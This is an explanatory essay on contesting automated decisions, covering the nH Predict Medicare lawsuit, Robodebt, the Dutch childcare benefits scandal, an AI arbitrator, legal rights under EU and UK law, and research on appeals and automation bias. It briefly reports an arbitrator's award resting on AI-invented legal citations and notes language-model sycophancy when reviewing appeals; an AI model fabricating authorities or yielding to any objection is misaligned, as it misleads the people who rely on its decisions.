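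The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the company naviHealth and its nH Predict program. The timing is suspicious, but the rise could also have come from naviHealth's staff and targets, and a higher denial rate doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, includes no ruling on the merits and no order allowing the patients to sue on behalf of everyone affected. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the patients until 31 December to ask for such an order and said the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. In September the court extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others, so a trial may come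 later than that.

### Rules that require individual decisions

Federal rules that took effect in 2024, after Lokken's care, prohibit Medicare Advantage insurers from relying on software instead of a patient's specific circumstances to decide whether care is medically necessary. A physician or another suitable professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare issued guidance on the situation in the lawsuit. Under that guidance, an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but it can't end the care on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition.

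California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, has similar requirements. Software that an insurer uses to judge medical necessity must consider the patient's own medical history and clinical circumstances, and can't rely solely on data about a group. Only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 mainly protects people with other kinds of insurance.

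Because of the word "solely", an insurer could comply on paper with a program that uses a patient's own details but gives them very little weight. nH Predict reportedly uses those details as well as data on other patients. The duty to reassess patients is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether the reassessment came before the letter ending cover. But the inspector would need something like a paired-case test to find out whether the reassessment could have changed the decision.

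### Why overturned appeals don't give an error rate

Social media posts in September 2026 claimed that nH Predict had an error rate of 90 per cent. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, traced the figure to the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were later reversed. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. The 0.2 per cent figure seems to come from a study by the health research organisation KFF, which the original *Complaint* (2023) cites in its first footnote. That study covered plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance.

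Potter gives better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023, insurers decided nearly 50 million requests to approve care in advance and denied 3.2 million of them. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the denials, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. These figures cover every insurer and every kind of care, so they don't measure nH Predict either.

They also barely narrow the range of possible error rates. Twelve per cent of 3.2 million denials is 384,000 appeals. If 80 per cent succeeded, insurers reversed about 307,000 denials, or roughly 10 per cent of the total. Nobody reconsidered the other 2.8 million. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if all the unappealed ones were correct, to 98 per cent, if none were.

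The appealed cases aren't representative, because people who appeal differ from people who don't. A patient whose doctor is outraged by the denial will probably appeal and win, while one who half expected the denial may not appeal. This raises the success rate on appeal above the true error rate. But a patient with dementia and no family may have an excellent case and never appeal, which lowers the success rate relative to the error rate.

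Suppose two insurers each deny 1,000 requests, and the appeal process always reaches the right answer:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 300 | 900 |
| Wrong denials that patients appeal | 108 | 108 |
| Correct denials that patients appeal | 12 | 12 |
| Appeals that succeed | 90% | 90% |
| Share of all denials that were wrong | 30% | 90% |

The two insurers have identical appeal records, although B wrongly denies three times as many patients. Patients with good cases are much more likely to appeal than patients with bad ones at A, but the two groups appeal at the same rate at B.

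A denial can be reasonable on the original file and still be overturned, for example because the hospital sends in a missing scan with the appeal. An appeal can also succeed only in part. According to the complaint, as MDedge reported it, UnitedHealth stopped paying for Dale Tetzloff's stroke rehabilitation after 20 days. An appeal extended this to 40 days, but his physician had recommended 100. *The AIgorithm That Said No*, from the American Council on Science and Health, reports that 80 per cent of appeals in 2024 succeeded, including partial reversals like his.

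A better way to estimate the error rate is to review a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The US health department's inspector general did this for a 2022 report. Expert reviewers examined 250 denials of advance approval that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and found that 13 per cent of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the 80 per cent success rate on appeal. The sample is old, however, and the figure doesn't separate decisions that involved algorithms from those that didn't.

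Appeals are more useful for finding out what goes wrong than for measuring how often it happens. If insurers kept losing appeals over patients who had developed infections, investigators would know to test the system on pairs of cases that differ only in whether the patient has an infection.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to demand money back from people who had received benefits. Under Australian law, many benefits were calculated fortnightly, so people had to report their earnings for each fortnight. The scheme took a person's yearly earnings from the tax office, often divided them equally among 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

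Suppose a student earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. The scheme divides her 26,000 dollars by the 26 fortnights in the year and counts 1,000 dollars as earnings in each one, including the 13 in which she had no work. It then calculates a debt she doesn't owe.

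Robodebt averaged people's income and ignored when they had earned it. This harmed its victims, although averaging would help the claimant with five paydays.

The responsibility lies with officials and ministers, not with the software or the law. The software did the arithmetic its designers had asked for, and the law required them to use fortnightly earnings. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation.

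People could correct the calculation by supplying payslips, but some no longer had them. The government had shifted much of the work of finding this evidence from its staff to the people themselves. Early letters asked people to check their yearly income without making clear that the scheme would average it, so someone could help create a false debt by truthfully confirming the total.

The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. According to the 2021 Federal Court judgment approving a settlement, the government had claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people on this basis.

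Robodebt didn't need any AI, though it is often cited as a warning about AI. A language model given only the yearly total would have done no better. Even the original software could have reached the right answer with the student's payslips, because it could use fortnightly figures when people entered them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, working parents receive an allowance that covers much of the cost of childcare. For years the tax authority made parents repay a full year's allowance if their paperwork was incomplete or they had not paid all of their own share. Suppose a year's care costs 10,000 euros and the allowance covers 9,000. A mother who paid 800 euros of her 1,000-euro share could have to repay the entire 9,000, even though her children had attended and the childminder had received 9,800.

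The authority disregarded how much parents had paid, how small the mistake was and whether they had meant to deceive. Its officials read the law as requiring all or nothing. Human judges at the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, reviewed individual cases for years and upheld that harsh reading. In October 2019, the court ruled that the law left room to consider the parents' circumstances.

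Officials also judged parents as a group. When they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped the allowance of every parent who used it, and some assumed that about 80 per cent of such parents were at fault. In 2020 a parliamentary committee called the result an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

Software played a narrower part. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk and sent those with the highest scores to an official. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that applicants without Dutch nationality got higher risk scores, and that the official was not told why an application had scored highly. The model therefore made some parents more likely to be checked because of their nationality, which should have been irrelevant. But a check would have done much less damage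 if officials had then asked the mother for the missing 200 euros.

A better model would have spread the checks more fairly, but the all-or-nothing rule would have remained. A paired-case test of the software alone would have missed most of the problem, because people decided whether to reclaim the money. Testers would have had to follow two versions of a file through the whole process, one with a small shortfall and one with an invented child, to discover that both families could lose the entire benefit.

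### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, two sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and the ruling, called an award, is normally binding. The AI arbitrator that Vos mentioned, from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), became available on 3 November 2025. It handles only two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, and both sides have to opt in, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The developers trained the system on the AAA's construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

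The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2025) describes the four stages of the process. The parties submit their claims and evidence. The system summarises each side's submissions, and the parties check the summaries for accuracy. It then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. Finally, a human arbitrator reviews the draft, which the parties never see, then revises it if necessary and issues the award.

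The second stage addresses the fear of being overlooked. Suppose an owner withholds part of a builder's payment because the work finished six days late, and the builder has submitted an email showing that the owner had locked the site for six days. If the summary mentions the delay but not the email, the builder can correct the summary before the system drafts anything.

This only works if the builder realises that the email matters. Checking the summary also doesn't show how the system will use the email, just as Robodebt's victims confirmed their yearly income without learning how the scheme would use it. The parties can't see the draft, so they have to rely on the human arbitrator to notice if it wrongly blames the builder.

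The AAA says the system is not yet suitable for complex or subjective cases, and it doesn't handle live witnesses. These limits are sensible at the start, but they exclude many of the cases in which people most want a human judge. The AAA plans to add other industries, other types of case and larger claims.

In early testing, the AAA found that the system settled disputes 20 to 25 per cent faster and cut costs by at least 35 per cent. Results from real cases since the launch are hard to find. The most useful figures would be how often parties correct the summaries and how often arbitrators change the drafts. Frequent corrections would suggest that the second stage catches real omissions. A low rate of changed drafts could mean either that the drafts are good or that the arbitrators approve them too readily.

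The AAA could tell these explanations apart by having arbitrators decide a random sample of cases before seeing the system's drafts, then comparing their decisions with the drafts. If arbitrators often disagreed with the system when working alone but rarely changed its drafts, they would probably be deferring to it.

### The Canadian award

A Canadian court has dealt with a case in which an arbitrator apparently relied too much on AI. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (Quebec Superior Court, 2026), a care home claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health body for places it said it had kept available. Their agreement required notice of a dispute within 90 days. The health body gave its final refusal in November 2021, and the notice came in August 2024. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

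In his own reasoning, the arbitrator relied on a legal article and four earlier decisions. Nobody could find the article, and none of the four decisions existed. The reference numbers given for the three court decisions led to unrelated rulings. Justice Martin Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had probably handed his authority to AI and failed to check the result. On 22 April 2026 he annulled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning.

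Sheehan annulled the award because the parties had chosen a particular arbitrator to decide their dispute, and he apparently hadn't decided it himself. This doesn't show that AI got the case wrong, since Quebec courts can't annul an award merely because of a legal mistake. Sheehan also rejected a separate argument that the time limit was against public policy, noting that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract. A new arbitrator could therefore read genuine authorities and dismiss the claim again. Sheehan added that minor use of AI, or its use on a less important point, might not lead to annulment.

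He also listed general risks of AI in court, one of which is close to uniqueness neglect. He wrote that computer programs follow a programmed logic to a predetermined result, and that AI generally can't take account of human values whose application varies with the circumstances. This describes a scoring formula better than a language model, though a language model is the more likely source of invented citations. His ruling didn't depend on this claim about AI, and he cited no test of it.

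Sheehan's remarks on written reasons are more relevant to the AI arbitrator. He quoted the Court of Appeal's observation that people who judge often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it. An arbitrator who receives a finished draft doesn't have to write those reasons. Careful review should catch a citation to a decision that doesn't exist, since anyone can look it up, but it is less likely to catch a plausible award that the arbitrator would have abandoned while writing the reasons for it.

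## Rights and procedures for contesting an AI decision

**Contestability** is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. It is especially useful for individual circumstances, because the person usually knows about them even if the system's designers never thought of them. For example, a claimant whose form had no field for pay dates can still get the right result if someone reopens the decision.

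### What a challenge needs

To win, the claimant with five paydays has to know that the office has refused her claim and that she may challenge the refusal. The refusal letter has to give a reason specific enough for her to work out which fact is missing. She then needs a way to submit that fact and a reviewer who reads it and can grant the claim. The office should also reply to her point about the paydays, because otherwise she can't tell whether the reviewer rejected it or never considered it.

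A weakness at one step limits what the others can achieve. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 100 people a benefit, and 80 of them understand that they can challenge the decision. If 40 of those work out which fact matters, half of them send it in, and the reviewer corrects 70 per cent of the cases that arrive, 14 people get the benefit. A perfect reviewer would raise this to 20, but a letter that made the missing fact clear to all 80 would raise it to 28, even with the imperfect reviewer.

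A challenge differs from what some computer scientists call "recourse", which means telling people what they could change to get a different answer. Recourse assumes the decision was correct. Advice to earn a dollar less next month does not help a claimant who already qualifies because the policy averages her pay over the year.

### Data protection law in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract with the person requires it, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person has a right to human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. In the third, the law itself must provide suitable safeguards. A benefits office will usually rely on such a law, so a claimant's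 rights would depend heavily on what her own parliament wrote into it.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based on automated processing alone, which used to leave a gap when software produced a score or recommendation and someone else made the final decision. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after a German credit agency, SCHUFA, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision, but the Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an office might not escape Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the software recommends. Under the ruling, though, a person can successfully challenge a score and still not get the loan, because the agency can't make the bank grant it.

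In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what explanation people are owed for an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might comply by telling her how much the result would have changed with different data. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator decides how much she may see.

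Such an explanation is close to a paired-case test for one person. However, the Court was referring to data the system had taken into account, so a truthful explanation need not mention payday data that the software never received.

Article 22 may change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with exceptions and objects that the European Commission wants to abandon the ban and make automated decisions easier. Member states seem less keen. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. They still have to negotiate the final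 law with the European Parliament, so the existing Article 22 still applies in December 2026.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many decisions that a person makes with a machine's help, which Article 22 of the GDPR can miss. It applies to high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. If a decision significantly affects people in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they are entitled to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). To get a new decision, they need another law, such as the GDPR or their country's rules on appeals.

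Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which the EU has postponed for these uses until 2 December 2027. In slides on the proposed delay, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that Article 86 would have no practical effect in the meantime because no system yet counts as high-risk. The final law, available on EUR-Lex, postpones the same rules, so this reasoning still holds.

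The Act applies to a system already in use before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly, except that public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A claimant refused with the help of an older government system may therefore have no right under Article 86 until then, and a bank customer may never get one if the bank doesn't significantly change its old system's design.

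The EU postponed the rules largely because technical standards and official guidance were late, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with other campaign groups, argues that better guidance and more resources would have solved that problem. It also warns that companies now have a reason to release systems before the deadline.

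### The United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with more permissive rules, which have been in force since February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by machine alone in most situations, though strict limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

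Those safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. This is a better test than whether an official signed the letter, but it depends heavily on how "meaningful" is interpreted. An office that wants to avoid the safeguards has an incentive to exaggerate how carefully its staff read each file.

### Different ideas of a right to contest

Laws that give people a right to contest a decision usually leave the details of the review to the organisation that made it. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) studied what people expect from such a right by analysing 65 responses to an Australian consultation on AI ethics, from companies, academics, public bodies and individuals. Most respondents described procedures that already exist for human decisions, such as an internal review followed by an ombudsman or a court, and several insisted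 on a human reviewer.

Lyons and colleagues question whether these procedures suit machines. When a system that nobody in the office fully understands refuses a claim, a human reviewer could check the input data, examine how the system works or decide the case afresh. The responses gave little guidance on which to choose. Only a fresh decision can help the claimant, because all the data on her form are correct. The responses also came mostly from universities and companies, not from the people such decisions affect most.

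In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban proposed that American law include a right to contest AI decisions, based on the tradition of due process. They classify such rights by whether the law sets precise rules or general standards, and by whether it regulates only the procedure or also what the person is entitled to. American law on credit-card bills, for example, sets precise rules, requiring a card company to acknowledge a written complaint about an error within 30 days and resolve it within 90. Article 22 of the GDPR is much vaguer because it doesn't define what contesting a decision involves.

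Precise rules, such as deadlines, are easier to enforce against an organisation that does not want to reconsider its decision. But a deadline guarantees the claimant only a prompt reply, which may be another refusal. The reviewer should also be required to consider any relevant fact the claimant sends, including one that no rule mentions. US Supreme Court justices made the same demand in *Lockett* for people facing the death penalty.

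Computer scientists have proposed designing AI systems so that people can challenge their decisions. *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, collects features that earlier researchers recommended, including explanations, requests for human review, ways to interact with the system before a decision is final, and tools that let outsiders examine it. Alfrink and colleagues want systems to respond to human intervention throughout their life, not only after a refusal. In the claimant's case, the form could show her the calculation before she submits her claim and include a question about whether anything unusual affected her income that month.

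A narrower proposal treats a challenge as a check on whether the system followed the rules. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) use the example of Lufthansa, whose automated ticket prices rose by up to 30 per cent after a rival airline went bankrupt. The airline could have written down in advance that cheap seats must sell out before more expensive ones go on sale, and that prices must stay within 30 per cent of their five-year average. If a customer complained, a program could check the records against both rules.

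This check would work well for the claimant if the office had a written rule about averaging pay and the software ignored it. It would not help with a circumstance the rule-makers had not foreseen, because it would show that the system had followed every rule. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect the method to work best where the rules are clear and depend little on facts outside the system.

### Which reviews people find fair

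Lyons and colleagues asked people what kind of review they would want after an algorithm had made an important decision about them (*What's the Appeal?*, 2022). They varied who carried out the review, whether the person could take part and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick result, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest. They said, among other reasons, that it gave them the best chance of a favourable outcome and that the reviewer could fully understand their situation. The second reason is close to uniqueness neglect, since it implies that a machine reviewer would understand less.

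Human oversight alone may not make a decision seem fairer, however. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues tested explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision with 267 people who considered loan applications (*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 2023). The chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. This is compatible with the preference for human reviewers, because supervising a system is different from listening to a person's objection. Participants also commented that they wanted the lender to consider personal circumstances and to treat everyone consistently, two aims that can conflict.

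Who reviews an appeal also seems to matter. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite earlier research in which people thought an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker heard it. People might well react the same way if an office sends their challenge back to the same model, even if the model gives the new fact proper weight.

Appeals don't always make a decision seem fairer. In an experiment published in 2020, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues compared several ways of appealing a social media platform's automated decisions. None improved people's views of the system compared with having no appeal. Many participants objected to the platform's aims or to automation itself, and an appeal about one post was unlikely to resolve those objections.

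Real appeals can be much worse than imagined ones. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation, 230 of whom had appealed. Many reported finding no instructions or receiving no reply after appealing. Such experiences may explain why people don't trust a right of appeal until they see it work.

### Reviewers who defer to the system

A human reviewer adds little if they accept the machine's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. These are the shares of scans that the radiologists classified correctly:

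| Radiologists | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts misread most scans when the suggestion was wrong. Unlike them, a reviewer hearing an appeal has the advantage of knowing that somebody thinks the first decision was a mistake. But a busy official who handles many unconvincing complaints may assume that this one is unconvincing too.

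Officials don't always defer to algorithms. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with samples of 605, 904 and 1,345 people, the last sample consisting of civil servants (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied American staff who screened reports of child abuse with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those, even when overriding one required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families, which probably helped them notice the errors.

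Reviewers are probably less likely to defer to an AI decision when they have their own information and enough time to use it. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people often can't provide the protection these policies promise. He wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. For appeals, a sensible precaution is to give the reviewer the claimant's file and letter first, and the system's refusal only after the reviewer has reached a view. This costs more than having someone approve the refusal, which is not really a review.

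### The burden on the person affected

A right to challenge helps only people who use it, and those with the most to lose may be the least able to. Someone who is ill, can't read official letters easily or has lost their payslips may give up, while a well-organised applicant with a weaker case appeals. Very few patients appeal against insurance denials, although those who do often win. In its response to the Australian consultation, the Gradient Institute described the right to contest as merely an opportunity, which people will use to very different degrees depending on their knowledge, time and money.

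Offices can reduce the burden of contesting a decision by letting welfare advisers challenge on someone's behalf and by allowing group claims. After a successful challenge, they can also search for similar cases. For example, people paid weekly have five paydays in about four months of every year. If one of them successfully challenges a refusal caused by a five-payday month, the office can use pay dates to find others it refused for the same reason.

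Officials may not want to look for flaws that affect people who haven't appealed. Lyons and colleagues point out that Australia's appeals tribunal overturned some Robodebt demands because the scheme itself was flawed, but the government kept using it against thousands of people who had not appealed. They also cite the AI Now Institute, a research group, which found that governments had resisted reform by arguing that appeals would correct any errors. Lyons and colleagues therefore regard contestability as the last line of defence, to be used alongside audits and independent oversight.

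A right of appeal can reassure people without helping them, as the hearing did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. This is a good reason to distrust satisfaction surveys, but not to abolish appeals. The office should publish how often and why challenges change decisions.

The opposite worry is that human reviewers will be too easily moved. National Australia Bank told the consultation that human review can introduce bias and make results harder to reproduce. The bail judges who overrode a risk score show that this can happen. An office can guard against it by having two reviewers independently decide some of the same challenges and checking how often they disagree.

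### Challenges as a field test

When a person contests a decision by adding a fact, the result is something like a paired case, with one decision made without the fact and one made with it. Testers don't have to invent the fact or guess which circumstances occur in practice. But a second review can change a decision even without new information, so the office also needs to know what that review would have decided without the added fact.

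Suppose an office logs 500 challenges. Welfare advisers, who don't know the results, judge that 200 of them contain a new fact that should reverse the refusal under the policy. For comparison, the office has other reviewers reconsider all 500 original files without the new material. In this invented example, the results are as follows:

| Challenges | Reversed with the new material | Reversed without it | Difference |
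|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with a decisive new fact | 120 (60%) | 30 (15%) | 45 points |
| 300 without one | 60 (20%) | 45 (15%) | 5 points |

The 45 points estimate the case responsiveness of the whole appeal procedure, including its human reviewers, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The 5 points may reflect distraction, such as a reviewer's reaction to an angry or well-written letter, but a difference this small could be due to chance. The most useful files are the 80 refusals that stood despite a decisive fact. The office should reopen them and check whether they share a circumstance.

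To measure how much reviewers defer to the system, the office could randomly choose which reviewers see its refusal before they decide. If those reviewers reversed 45 per cent of wrongful refusals and the others reversed 75 per cent, showing reviewers the refusal would deprive 30 in every 100 wrongly refused claimants of their benefit.

If a language model reviews the challenges, the office should submit each one in a fresh session. Otherwise, someone reading the log could mistake the sycophancy that Suttle and Lillis found for attention to new facts. The office could test whether the model changes its decision after any objection by adding to some files a letter about as long as a real challenge but with no relevant facts. To be able to rerun the original decision, the office also has to keep the inputs and the version of the system that used them, as Aler Tubella and colleagues recommend.

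The log includes only people who complained, and they tend to send facts they already think are important. To learn about the others, the office could have advisers telephone a random sample of refused claimants who did not challenge, and ask about their work, health and family. If 30 of 200 calls turned up a decisive fact, about 15 per cent of the unchallenged refusals would be wrong on the full facts. The advisers could then submit those 30 challenges themselves.
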